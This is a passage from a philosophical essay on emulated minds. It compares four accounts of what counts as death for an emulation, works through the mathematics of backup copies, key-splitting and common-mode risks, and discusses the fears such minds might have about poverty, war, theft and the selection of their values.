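AI companies already store models that they no longer run for the public, though it is uncertain whether such models have experiences. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises with their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. In *An update on our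 model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company does not commit to doing the same for every future model.

### Poverty as a cause and as a criterion

Poverty can cause a death without being the death itself. A man who can't afford insulin may die because he is poor, but he is still alive while penniless, and his death is what later happens to his body. Similarly, if the firm erases Mara because of an unpaid bill, the erasure is her death and the unpaid bill is its cause. Anyone can accept this, whatever their definition of death. The livelihood view is the stronger claim that having no one to pay is itself death, or is equally bad.

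Simple cases count against the claim that an emulation is literally dead once nobody will pay to run her. Suppose Mara has paid until Friday, and nobody will pay for any time after that. On Wednesday she is still awake and arguing with the firm about it, though she already has nobody willing to pay for more time. Or suppose a forgotten solar-powered computer keeps running her for a century. She is plainly alive during that time, even though nobody is paying.

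A defender could reply that the view applies only to emulations that have stopped. But then payment is no longer what matters, because an emulation needs something to run it and money is only the usual way to get that. The revised view amounts to saying that a permanent loss of experience is death, so it has the same difficulty with Mara and Tom. Changing prices make the difficulty worse. If cheaper electricity or chips halved the cost of computing overnight, and a charity therefore decided to run 10,000 stored minds, none of them would turn out to have been dead the day before.

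The best argument for the literal claim is that other people's decisions already help determine when a human being dies. An organ donor whose heart stopped five minutes ago is dead partly because nobody is going to restart it. If a decision not to resuscitate can have this effect, then arguably so can a decision not to pay to run an emulation.

One difference is that doctors who withhold resuscitation are usually following the wishes of the patient or the family, whereas Mara wants to go on and her creditors are refusing. Another is that the decision about the donor soon becomes irreversible, while someone could take pity on Mara at any time in the next 500 years. Calling her dead is also dangerous in practice, because a firm that could declare its customers dead when they stopped paying could erase them and claim that it had killed nobody. Whether the firm should have a duty to keep her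 is a separate question, but the definition of death shouldn't settle it in the firm's favour.

The weaker claim, that she is as good as dead, is much more convincing. It concerns what she can look forward to, and someone who wants more experience has little reason to prefer endless storage to erasure. The last-copy view overlooks this. Mara could spend her last $10 on extra backups, which would make her very unlikely ever to be lost but leave nothing to pay for waking her up.

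### When an owner pays

The livelihood view treats having someone to pay for running you as good fortune, but whether it is depends on why they are paying. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He argues that most people wouldn't regard them as human, and neither would the law. Humans would choose whom to copy and would favour docile personalities. Employers could then make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they could do, and demand the same from all the others under threat of terrible pain.

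In a review on the economics site Econlib, Caplan objected to Hanson's claim that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or sudden death, asking why their creators wouldn't use these as threats. Hanson replied that most people in history haven't been slaves, even in very competitive societies, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He added that emulations would be copies of some of the most productive people alive, and that pain doesn't motivate such people now. In *The Age of Em*, he also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since a free worker would cost hardly any more than a slave.

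Caplan answered on Econlib that the research on motivation concerns workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and he thinks fear made them work extremely hard at a complex task. He accepts that harsh quotas often fail when a slave owner doesn't know what each worker can do. For example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. With emulations, the owner would learn what each worker can do by testing copies.

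They may not provide much information. One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, pointed out that a human who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the workers' time. Their managers would have to be emulations too, and McCluskey expects those managers to feel empathy for their workers. Hanson's point about profit is also a good reason to doubt that slavery would be universal, but some owners could still be cruel for other reasons. Caplan's argument requires only that law and sympathy fail, which is easy to imagine given history.

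Caplan calls his scenario a great outcome because he doesn't believe emulations would be conscious. If they are conscious, the scenario is a serious problem for the livelihood view. An enslaved emulation's owner would have every reason to keep paying for her computer, so the livelihood view would count her life as more secure than a free worker's. Hanson's 1994 essay describes people who would rather not have that security. An upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working under torture, so some uploads might fit their bodies with skulls that destroy the brain if anyone breaks in.

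### Mara's unpaid bill

In event (f), Mara's money runs out and the firm stores her, with nobody else paying to run her. On the last-copy view she hasn't died, and on the degree view she has lost nothing so far. The one-copy view is less clear here than it was about pauses, because something could continue from her latest state, but perhaps nothing ever will. Its defenders have to decide whether she survives as long as somebody could resume her or only if somebody does, which is again the choice between irreversible and permanent loss.

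On the livelihood view, Mara is as good as dead if nobody will ever pay to run her, but nobody can know that at first. Her prospects depend on things outside the disk, such as whether computing becomes cheaper or Mara-2 has a job. Hanson expects lineages to share their finances and suggests that lenders might lend to a whole lineage instead of a single copy. If Mara-2 can spare 10 cents a year, Mara can run at one-thousandth speed.

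Mara could also have slowed down or gone into storage while she still had $10, and let the money grow. Now that she has nothing, waiting would earn her no interest. At the table's prices, storing her costs the firm a hundred-millionth of a dollar a year, so it would save almost nothing by erasing her, but she could still be lost if no one remembered that the disk holds a person.

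## How likely it is that every backup is lost

Storage costs so little that Mara's firm could keep many backups of her, and each extra copy makes it less likely that all of them will be lost together. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many copies a person would need for a chance of lasting forever. They found that surprisingly few are enough, but only if the copies fail independently.

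### Independent losses

Suppose each copy has the same probability μ of disappearing in a given period, independently of the others. With N copies, the chance that all of them disappear in the same period is μ^N. If at least one survives, the firm uses it to replace the lost ones before the next period begins. The running copy counts towards N because the firm can make new backups from it, so Mara and her two backups make three copies, not counting Mara-2.

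As an illustration, let μ be 0.01 a year, which is close to the rates disk manufacturers have claimed. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) cites figures from around 2005 that imply a yearly failure rate of about 1.4% for a cheap disk and 0.6% for an expensive one.

If a copy has a 1% chance of being lost each year, its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Two copies have a one in 10,000 chance of both being lost in a given year, so they have about the same chance of lasting 10,000 years. Three copies have about the same chance of lasting a million years. Buying better disks helps much less than adding copies, since the expensive disk cost 14 times as much per byte and failed about half as often.

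Saving more often doesn't reduce the chance of losing every backup either. If the firm saved Mara every five minutes instead of every midnight, she would lose less experience in an accident, but she would still have three copies.

### A chance of lasting for ever

To last for ever, an emulation has to get through every period. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of doing so is

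P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

If the number of copies stops growing and the danger to each copy stays constant, every later factor is the same number, slightly below 1. The product then approaches zero, however many copies there are. Three copies have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten million.

The number of copies must therefore keep growing, but it can grow slowly. P is greater than zero if the sum of the yearly risks, μ^N(1) + μ^N(2) + μ^N(3) and so on, is finite. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had already shown that adding one copy a year is enough. On that schedule, the chance of lasting for ever is about 29% even if every copy has a 50% chance of failing each year, but the firm would need a million copies after a million years.

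Sandberg and Armstrong showed that far fewer will do. They let N(t) equal log_a(t), the power of a that equals t, and rewrote the risk in year t:

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ)

If a lies between 1 and 1/μ, then log_a μ is less than −1, so the yearly risk falls faster than 1/t and its sum over all years is finite. The firm must round the number of copies to a whole number, but this doesn't change the result.

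With μ at 0.01, a can be any number between 1 and 100. If the firm chooses 10 and rounds so that it starts with one copy, the schedule looks like this:

| Years | Copies | Risk of total loss each year | Risk over the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 8.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 to 999 | 3 | 1 in a million | 0.09% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.009% |

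Each later stretch is about a tenth as dangerous as the one before, so nearly all the danger comes in the first nine years, when there is a single copy. The emulation would need only seven copies after a million years and ten after a billion, and its chance of surviving every stretch is about 90%. Keeping one more copy throughout would raise that chance to about 99.9%.

The number of copies can also grow too slowly. If a is 100, the firm keeps one copy until year 99, two until year 9,999 and three until year 999,999. The chance of surviving each stretch is then about 37%, and because there are infinitely many stretches, the chance of surviving them all is zero.

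### Replacing lost copies

Sandberg and Armstrong also give a formula for R, the rate at which the firm must make copies:

R = log_a(t+1) / (μ log_a t)

The paper defines μ as the share of copies that disappears, but this formula seems to treat it as the share that survives. With μ at 0.01, R would approach 100, as if the firm had to turn each surviving copy into 100 every year to keep the number steady.

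A fresh derivation gives a much lower rate. If a share μ disappears, (1 − μ)N(t) copies remain on average, and the firm has to bring the total up to N(t+1):

new copies = N(t+1) − (1 − μ)N(t) = μN(t) + [N(t+1) − N(t)]

The term μN(t) replaces the losses, and the part in square brackets is growth. The corrected R is N(t+1) / ((1 − μ)N(t)), which approaches 1/(1 − μ), or about 1.01. A firm with seven copies would have to replace one about every 14 years, and would not need an eighth copy until year 10 million. Sandberg and Armstrong's main conclusion still holds, and the policy requires much less copying than their formula implies.

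All this assumes that somebody notices a loss and repairs it quickly. A disk can decay without visible signs, so a damaged backup of Mara might seem fine until the firm tried to restore her. Baker and colleagues calculated that data on two disks would last 32 years on average if nobody checked for silent errors, with a 79% chance of loss within 50 years. Checking three times a year raises the average to more than 6,000 years and cuts the 50-year risk to 0.8%. A one-petabyte backup would fill nearly 7,000 disks of the size they considered, so random faults are much more likely to damage part of a mind than to erase all of it.

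### Dangers that reach every copy

A common-mode risk is a danger that can destroy all the copies at once. Suppose such a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and each of the N copies also has its own yearly risk μ of 1%. The yearly chance of total loss is then 0.0001 + 0.9999 × μ^N. The expected survival in years is one divided by this number.

| Copies | Expected survival, independent losses only | Expected survival with the common-mode risk |
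|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 99 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 9,900 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 9,999 years |
| 10 | 100 billion billion years | 10,000 years |

The third copy still nearly doubles the expected survival, but the fourth adds only 1%. Copies beyond the fourth make almost no difference. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, in which one cause destroys every copy, to matter more in practice than the chance of losing each copy separately.

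Distance protects copies from war only if it also separates the people and services they depend on. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a second centre across the river took over as planned. But according to Baker and colleagues, the chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

A software fault can ruin both backups however far apart they are. If a fault corrupts Mara's saved state one midnight, the firm will overwrite two good backups with two bad ones, and an accident the next morning could leave nothing to restore. Updating the two sites on alternate nights would protect her against this, although she might lose an extra day of experience in an accident.

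A lost encryption key is another such danger if every backup uses the same one. The storage provider may also go bankrupt or delete an inactive account. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who lost all her photographs on the website Ofoto because she had not bought anything within the required time. The company had sent warnings to an old email address. Mara could disappear in a similar way after her money runs out in event (f).

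Many dangers reach some copies but not others. In a simple example from Sandberg and Armstrong, a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent. M copies then give as much protection as 1 + (1 − r)M independent ones. If Mara had ten copies and five were in the same building, the ten would protect her as well as six independent copies.

Baker and colleagues also consider failures that make further failures more likely. In their example, a disk fails once in 1.4 million hours on average and takes 20 minutes to repair. If failures are independent, each extra copy multiplies the data's expected survival time by about 4.2 million. In the worst case they consider, where one failure makes the next much more likely, each extra copy multiplies that time by only ten. They recommend keeping copies in different places, on different hardware and software, and under different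 organisations.

Eubanks points out that living things achieve independence by varying. Some members of a species survive a disaster because they live elsewhere or eat something different. A backup can't vary much and still be a backup of Mara, so the variation has to come from the machines and institutions around it.

If the common-mode risk never falls towards zero, Mara will eventually disappear however many copies she has. If it falls fast enough, she again has a chance of lasting for ever. Eubanks measures the total future risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial level of danger that would be as dangerous as the whole future. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 a year and halves every century, the whole future is as dangerous as 145 years at the initial risk, and the chance of escaping disaster for ever is about 98.6%. But Mara can't lower this risk by adding backups,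 because making war or software faults that much rarer would take political and technical progress.

Sandberg and Armstrong also note that the universe may eventually be unable to sustain matter that stores information, which would destroy every copy. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, accept that careful design could make total loss very unlikely even over cosmic timescales, but they still think emulation can offer only "a receding probability horizon of death".

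### More copies for a thief

Each extra copy makes it much less likely that a disaster will destroy every copy of Mara, but somewhat more likely that a thief will steal one. If each copy has a probability s of theft in a year, the chance that someone steals at least one of N copies is 1 − (1 − s)^N, or roughly N × s when the risk is small. Restoring a backup doesn't undo a theft, since the thief can go on running the stolen copy, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear this. A large collection of backups might also attract terrorists, as Sandberg and Armstrong note, so extra copies could even increase the risk of destruction.

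Encrypting the backups makes them useless to a thief without the key, but then the firm has to protect the key from both loss and theft. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses this problem by splitting a key into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

His method hides the key in a curve. Suppose that k is 3. The firm draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, then gives each of five people a different point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can redraw the curve and read off the key. Two holders can't work out the key, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any value. The actual calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every key equally likely for those two holders.

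Suppose that each copy or piece has a 1% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of being stolen in any given year, and that these events are all independent. Suppose also that the firm issues a new set of pieces every year, so that a thief can't collect them gradually.

| How the firm keeps the key | Loss of the key in a year | Theft of the key in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
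| Five copies | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |
| Five pieces, any three of which are enough | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Splitting the key gives up some of the protection that five full copies provide against loss, but makes theft far less likely. If three of the five key holders refuse to cooperate, nobody can restore Mara. Encrypting her backups also doesn't protect her while she is running. Linssen and Lemmens quote Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system running an emulation can erase or change it, and that someone might copy it undetected.

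### What Mara loses with her backups

When both of Mara's backups disappear in event (d), she loses no memories or experience, but she is less protected because she now has one copy instead of three. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, her yearly risk of total loss rises from one in a million to one in 100.

The danger of losing every backup depends on how long Mara goes without one. If the backups disappear at 6 p.m. and the firm makes new ones at midnight, the chance that an accident destroys her in between is about one in 146,000. If nobody notices for a year, the chance is one in 100.

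We can now roughly compare (d) with event (b), in which Mara loses 18 hours. If she is 35, she has had 306,800 hours of experience. Multiplying that by the risk gives an expected loss of about two hours if the firm replaces the backups by midnight, and 128 days if it takes a year. The expected loss reaches 18 hours if replacement takes a little over two days. These calculations include only past experience. Someone who holds the last-copy view will take (d) more seriously than the figures suggest, because on that view a total loss would also be a death.

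In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson compares emulations to valuable software, where erasing the last copy may be an enormous loss but erasing a typical copy is a very small one. In the model, going from four copies to three raises the yearly risk of losing every copy by about one in a million, whereas going from two to one raises it by about one in 100.

Suppose the firm replaces Mara's backups at midnight, nothing has happened in the meantime, and she never finds out. It isn't obvious that she was any worse off that evening. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, considers a similar case. Bao has a heart defect that gives her a 30% chance of sudden death each year, but because of a laboratory mix-up, everyone thinks she is healthy. Carol really is healthy. They live the same way for ten years, until both die in a car accident at 40.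 Herington agrees that anyone choosing between these lives in advance should prefer Carol's. But he thinks Bao's turned out just as good, because security contributes directly to a person's well-being only through what she believes and feels.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, disagrees. People have an interest in being safe, and he thinks a danger can set back this interest without their knowledge, just as hot weather can make it unsafe to go for a run. He is replying to Rowe, who argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests in this way. Rowe imagines a guardian who knows from a perfect prediction that a particular danger will cause no harm, and so would pay nothing to remove it. Stefánsson answers that if such a prediction is possible, there was no real risk.

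This is a poor guide to buying backups because it depends on what the guardian knows. At 6 p.m. nobody knows whether Mara will have an accident before midnight, so the firm has good reason to replace her backups immediately, whichever philosopher is right about the harm. The philosophers disagree more about what she has lost if the evening passes safely. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* treats deleting someone's backup as a wrong even if she never needs it, but Rowe can accept this, since imposing a risk on someone may be wrong without harming them. On Herington's view, Mara's evening gets worse only if someone tells her the backups are missing, although she could then ask for a new one at once.

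## What an emulated mind would fear

The four views agree on only two of Mara's six events: the week's pause and the disaster that destroys everything. In the table, "nothing" means that nothing that counts under that view has happened, though the event may be bad in other ways.

| Event | One-copy view | Last-copy view | Degree view | Livelihood view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The firm pauses Mara for a week | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
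| (b) An accident destroys Mara and the firm restores her | Death | Raised risk until the restore | Partial loss of 18 hours | Nothing, if the restored Mara is the same emulation |
| (c) The firm ends Mara-2 after a year | Death | Raised risk, with one copy fewer | Partial loss of a year | Death, unless paying for Mara counts for both |
| (d) Both backups are lost while Mara runs | Nothing | Raised risk | Raised risk of a much larger loss | Nothing |
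| (e) A disaster destroys every copy and backup | Two deaths | One death | Complete death | Death |
| (f) Mara's money runs out and the firm stores her | Nothing yet, or death if nobody ever resumes her | Raised risk, if nobody looks after the disk | Nothing yet | As good as death |

Two of the livelihood view's verdicts are conditional because the view requires somebody to pay for an emulation but includes no test for which later copies count as that emulation. The test has to come from one of the other views.

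### What each view makes dangerous

On the one-copy view, Mara has reason to fear every shutdown, because she can't be sure that the firm will resume her from her exact latest state. Backups don't help her, so event (d) makes no difference. She would do better to pay for a reliable power supply, or for a second machine running in exact sync with the first, so that her latest state would still exist if one failed.

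If Mara holds the last-copy view, she can be calm about the accident in (b) but should be alarmed by (d), even though she feels nothing when it happens. She would most fear common-mode risks, such as war or a shared software fault. Making more copies soon stops reducing these risks, so she would care about where the firm keeps its backups, what software it uses and how stable the country is.

On the degree view, her fear should grow with the time since her last backup. If she had an accident one minute after her midnight backup, she would lose almost nothing, but by 11 p.m. she would lose nearly a day. She would ask for a save before doing anything risky, and also on the evening of her wedding, to avoid losing that day. A long journey out of reach of the backup sites would frighten her even if it were no more dangerous than staying at home, because each day would add to what she could lose.

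On the livelihood view, poverty is the main danger. Mara could have perfect backups and still fear a cheaper competitor, a rise in the price of electricity or a demand for payment from her lender.

The same news could therefore frighten one emulation and please another. Suppose the firm announces that it will move all its backups into one cheap building and pass the savings on to customers. Someone with the last-copy view should object, someone with the livelihood view may welcome the smaller bill, and someone with the one-copy view has no reason to care either way.

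### Is being dead bad for anyone?

A definition of death doesn't show that death is worth fearing. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that it isn't:

1. Something is bad for a person only if she experiences it as bad.
2. While she is alive, she is not dead.
3. Once she is dead, she experiences nothing.
4. So being dead is not bad for her.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody is troubled by the endless time before their birth, so the time after their death shouldn't trouble them either.

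The main alternative is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay *Death*. It rejects the first step, holding that death is bad for someone because it takes away good life she would have had, even though she isn't there to miss it. On this account, the harm an event does to Mara is the value of the life she would have had without it, minus the value of the life she actually has. Nagel answered Lucretius that a person could have died later than she did but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. That answer is weaker for emulations, since the firm could have started the same backup 50 years earlier.

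The deprivation account cannot settle which of the four views is right, because applying it requires first deciding whose future is at stake. Suppose Mara would have lived another 40 years without the accident in (b). On the one-copy view, the woman who existed at 6 p.m. loses all 40, while on the degree view the loss is close to the 18 hours, because the restored Mara will live nearly all of those years. The account most clearly supports the fear of poverty, because endless storage takes away as much future as erasure does. It also supports the fear of common-mode disasters, since on all four views nobody has a future after one.

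If Epicurus was right, none of the four fears is justified as long as the ending is painless. Mara could still reasonably fear the fire itself, or the anxious weeks before an eviction. But his argument would console her less than it consoles a human, because it assumes that death is permanent. Somebody could restart a stored emulation centuries later and treat her cruelly. Lucretius wrote that if time reassembled our matter exactly as it is now, this would not concern us, because the chain of memory would have broken. A restored emulation does remember her earlier life, so by his reasoning her restoration should concern her, and an Epicurean emulation could fear being stored even if she did not fear being erased.

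Some people dread not existing, while others mainly want more of what life contains, such as seeing their children grow up. Epicurus addresses the dread but has less to offer the second group.

### Hardware, bodies and a 900-year life

Linssen and Lemmens doubt that emulation would rid anyone of the fear of death. They start from Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973), which argues that people cannot bear knowing that they will die, so they attach themselves to things that will outlive them, such as religions, countries and discoveries. An emulation would be anxious about her substrate, meaning the hardware and software that run her, and about the body through which she experiences the world, which might be a robot or a virtual figure.

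An emulated mind would have some reasons to worry less about death. She could run equally well on another chip, so only the irreversible loss of her data would end her, and backups would make most accidents partial losses. She would also see fewer reminders of death than humans, who often fall ill and hear that others have died.

Linssen and Lemmens still expect the anxiety to last. An economic crisis, a computer virus or the threat of war could remind emulations that they depend on machines somebody else controls, even if the worst outcome was unlikely. They compare this to terrorism, which people worry about although it is extremely unlikely to kill any particular person. They also think emulations would soon take any new level of safety for granted and demand more. If most losses came from damaged or stolen data, people would worry less about buildings and more about encryption.

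They also quote Becker's warning about very long lives. An accident would then take away 900 years instead of 90, which he thought would make death ten times more absurd and ten times more threatening. Some simple arithmetic supports him. If an emulation has a constant yearly risk p of total loss, she can expect to live for another 1/p years. The loss she should expect in the coming year is the risk multiplied by what she would lose:

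p × (1/p) = 1 year

An emulation with a 1% risk of dying each year stands to lose about 100 years of life, while one with a 0.01% risk stands to lose about 10,000. The expected loss from each year's risk is about one year in both cases. If fear follows expected loss, the second emulation will be just as afraid as the first, even though she is much better off.

What counts as death determines which accidents Becker's warning covers. On the one-copy view, it covers all of them, so a longer life makes every accident worse. On the degree view, someone with nightly backups loses at most a day in an accident, whether she would otherwise have lived for 90 years or 900, so the warning applies only to the loss of every copy.

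Anxiety about the body is harder to assess. Linssen and Lemmens argue that an emulation would still need some kind of body, because the parts of the brain that control movement and the senses are so closely connected with those that plan and reason. She could change her body's shape, sex or skin colour, but any body limits what she can perceive and do. They expect her to meet these limits every day, whereas hardware failures would be rare. If she couldn't afford a better body or struggled to control the one she had, she might feel trapped in it. This seems closer to frustration than to a fear of death. Becker linked the body to death because he thought our bodies constantly remind us that we will die, though a virtual body that never aged would be a weaker reminder.

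One experiment suggests that an emulation could be afraid for a body she didn't need. People who control a robot through its camera soon feel as if they are where the robot is. If somebody holds the robot over a cliff, the operators' skin and brains respond as they would to a threat to their own bodies. Mara might panic in the same way while her robot body was falling, even though she knew her computer was safe in another city. On all four views, the fall would not harm her.

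Linssen and Lemmens also repeat a story from Blascovich and Bailenson's book *Infinite Reality* (2011). Researchers told volunteers in a virtual reality study that they would make an avatar in each person's likeness and keep it for generations in a university's "digital vault". When the volunteers learned at the end that nobody would save the avatars, they became so angry that the researchers felt they had to abandon the study. The account gives no numbers, and some of the volunteers may simply have resented being misled. Still, the avatars contained none of their memories and could not have continued their lives on any of the four views. If people can become this attached to a likeness, an emulation who learned that the firm had never saved her backups would probably be furious.

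A little anxiety about death may be useful. Linssen and Lemmens mention the worry that people with a guaranteed existence would become passive and bored. They also point out that an emulation whose existence could never end would be trapped. Making copies of herself might soothe an anxious emulation, as having children soothes some humans.

### War and stolen minds

In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, and that their commanders need fear only the loss of bodies and brains, since the soldiers' experience and skill would survive. He saw this as another example of labour becoming cheaper. His claim that the soldiers need not fear death is true on the last-copy view and nearly true on the degree view. On the one-copy view, the soldiers can still die like any others, and their commanders have less reason to keep them alive.

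*The Age of Em* makes a similar prediction about civilians. Hanson thinks emulations need not fear death but would fear war, which could destroy the backups, the power stations and the wealth that pays for everyone's computers. He expects poverty to make wars more likely, the emulations' greater age to make them less likely, and large cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He also expects emulations' stories to contain less death than ours.

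*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives another reason to fear war. An attacker who erases a digital population but leaves the hardware intact can run their own workers on it the same day, whereas massacring a human population destroys most of what the country could produce. Attackers therefore have more to gain, and a security breach could amount to mass murder.

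They also worry that wars and revolutions might keep happening at their usual intervals, but measured in digital time. Suppose a society runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain and has one major war in each century of its own experience. A biological human would have to survive 800 wars to reach the age of 80. An emulation who had retired to human speed would face the same number in 80 years of her experience, and one who ran more slowly would face more.

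Theft is the other danger Hanson expects most emulations to fear. He says it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. A thief could question a stolen copy, restart it from the same state and try again until it revealed a password. If a lineage had spent years training one member as a surgeon, the thief could sell her skill without paying for the training. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence. He later predicted that mind theft would inspire great moral outrage and attract charity, though some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

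None of the four definitions explains the fear of theft, since stolen copies still exist. The last-copy view implies that a thief who hides Mara in a distant bunker has made her safer. The livelihood view doesn't explain the fear either, because the thief will pay to run her for as long as she is profitable.

The one-copy view has an odd implication about which thefts Mara should fear for her own sake. If someone steals last night's backup, the stolen copy continues Mara as she was at midnight, not as she is this afternoon. She can pity the copy as she would pity a sister, but she will not be the one who suffers. She does have a selfish reason to fear the theft of tonight's backup, because whoever wakes from it will continue her. On the degree view, both thefts should frighten her almost equally, which seems more natural.

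The fear of theft also depends less than the other fears on a theory of death. Epicurus would consider it reasonable because the stolen copy experiences the torture, and it is also reasonable on the deprivation account because her life is worse than it could have been.

### Which attitudes get copied

Hanson doesn't expect the average emulation to feel as the average human does about the ending of a copy. In his 1994 essay, he argued that copying would change the population's values even if nobody changed their mind, because people who regard a copy's ending as no worse than forgetting a party would make more copies than people who dread it.

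Suppose there are two lineages of 1,000 emulations each, and every member can make a copy to run a risky business venture. Nine ventures in ten fail, and the copy ends. The tenth earns enough to pay for 20 more copies. The first lineage refuses and stays at 1,000. In the second, 900 of the new copies end and 100 succeed, adding 2,000 more, so the lineage grows to 3,100. After five such rounds, the second lineage would have about 286,000 members and make up 99.7% of the combined population. Almost nobody surveyed would then mind ending a copy, because the willing lineage had grown and not because any emulation had learned something new about death.

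Hanson expects selection to work quickly, partly because copies inherit their values much more reliably than children do. Lenders will also look for people with unusual and pliable values, because those people are the most likely to repay them. Someone might even use the equivalent of drugs, or torture, to alter an emulation's values, restarting her from the same state until a method worked. Hanson doesn't recommend this and suspects it would be unnecessary, because people already vary so much. He also expects selection to have limits, because a lineage that made copies recklessly would grow at first and then lose out to one that invested more carefully.

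In *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant points out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happens to the copies. Such people would also have many copies, but the copies would be egoists too, and each would care a great deal about her own ending. Selecting people who are willing to make short-lived copies is therefore not quite the same as selecting copies who are willing to end. An employer who wanted copies willing to end would have to see how they behaved when their time was up.

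Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If members accept deletion, the group can save a member when she is most alert and use a fresh copy of her for each short task. It can also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Deleting copies before their values drift keeps the group's members trustworthy. If wages barely cover the cost of a computer, even a modest advantage from these methods could leave emulations who want to stay alive unable to afford one.

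According to Shulman, it doesn't matter why the members accept deletion. Some may agree with Parfit about what matters in survival. Others may think that deletion is death but accept it anyway, like a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. In a sense, natural selection has produced both kinds of acceptance, since worker bees die defending the hive without having any theory of identity.

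He also explains how an emulation with ordinary selfish concerns might help create such a group. Suppose A plans to split into B and C. She cares about both equally because each will continue her. But after the split, each may care only about herself. A would do better by her own standards if B and C cared about each other, so she has a reason to change their values before she splits.

Shulman illustrates the difference with a war in which an aggressor can destroy its enemy but will lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Self-concerned people would each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than the deletions on an ordinary day, because it could soon build new hardware and replace the lost members. Everyone else would therefore have good reason to fear a superorganism.

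A puzzle in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests the same attitude. An organization that runs 100 identical copies of you has almost run out of money. It can shut down 99 and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or it can take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way. On the last-copy view, you should choose the first option, because it guarantees your survival. On the one-copy view, your chance of survival is 1% under both options, provided you don't know which copy you are and the organization picks the survivor at random. A copy who strongly prefers the first option must care about something besides her own stream of experience.

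In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that emulations could get most of these gains through property rights, contracts and trade. A new copy could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. He compares the copy's situation to that of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. He expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

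He also doubts that shared values would spread far. They tend to be strong within a team or firm and weaker within a nation, and they are hard to keep uniform because people adapt to different circumstances. A group that kept returning to a single saved version of a worker would lose what its copies had learned in different jobs, because there may be no way to merge the copies. Evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might make them less flexible.

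Hanson has the stronger case against groups the size of a civilization, but a lineage needs only enough loyalty for its short-lived copies to end without protest, and he and Shulman agree that selection would favour this. They disagree about how much self-concern would remain. If Hanson is right, most emulations would accept the ending they had agreed to but would still fear theft, war and unexpected losses. In Shulman's more extreme case, an emulation would fear mainly for its group.

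### Spread is not proof

If nearly all emulations stopped minding the end of a copy, that would be almost no evidence about whether they were right. In the example of the two lineages, the relaxed attitude spreads because it leads to more copying, and it would spread just as fast if every ending were a death.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the human fear of death. Our ancestors survived partly because they were afraid of dying, and that fear would have helped them survive even if Epicurus was right that death doesn't harm the person who dies. Humans therefore can't treat their own attitude as the neutral starting point, and would have to argue for it just as emulations would have to argue for theirs.

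Caplan complains in his 2016 review for Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". He has a point. Forecasting that emulations will be untroubled by ending doesn't require a theory of identity, but anyone who uses that forecast to decide whether an emulated society would be good must know whether its short-lived copies are dying. Hanson's advice, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes, is to look closely at such a society from the point of view of its typical residents before rejecting it. He adds that if someone still rejects it, he can't confidently say they are wrong. His advice is sensible, but the typical resident would be someone whose ancestors agreed to be copied, so this point of view would leave out the lineages that refused.

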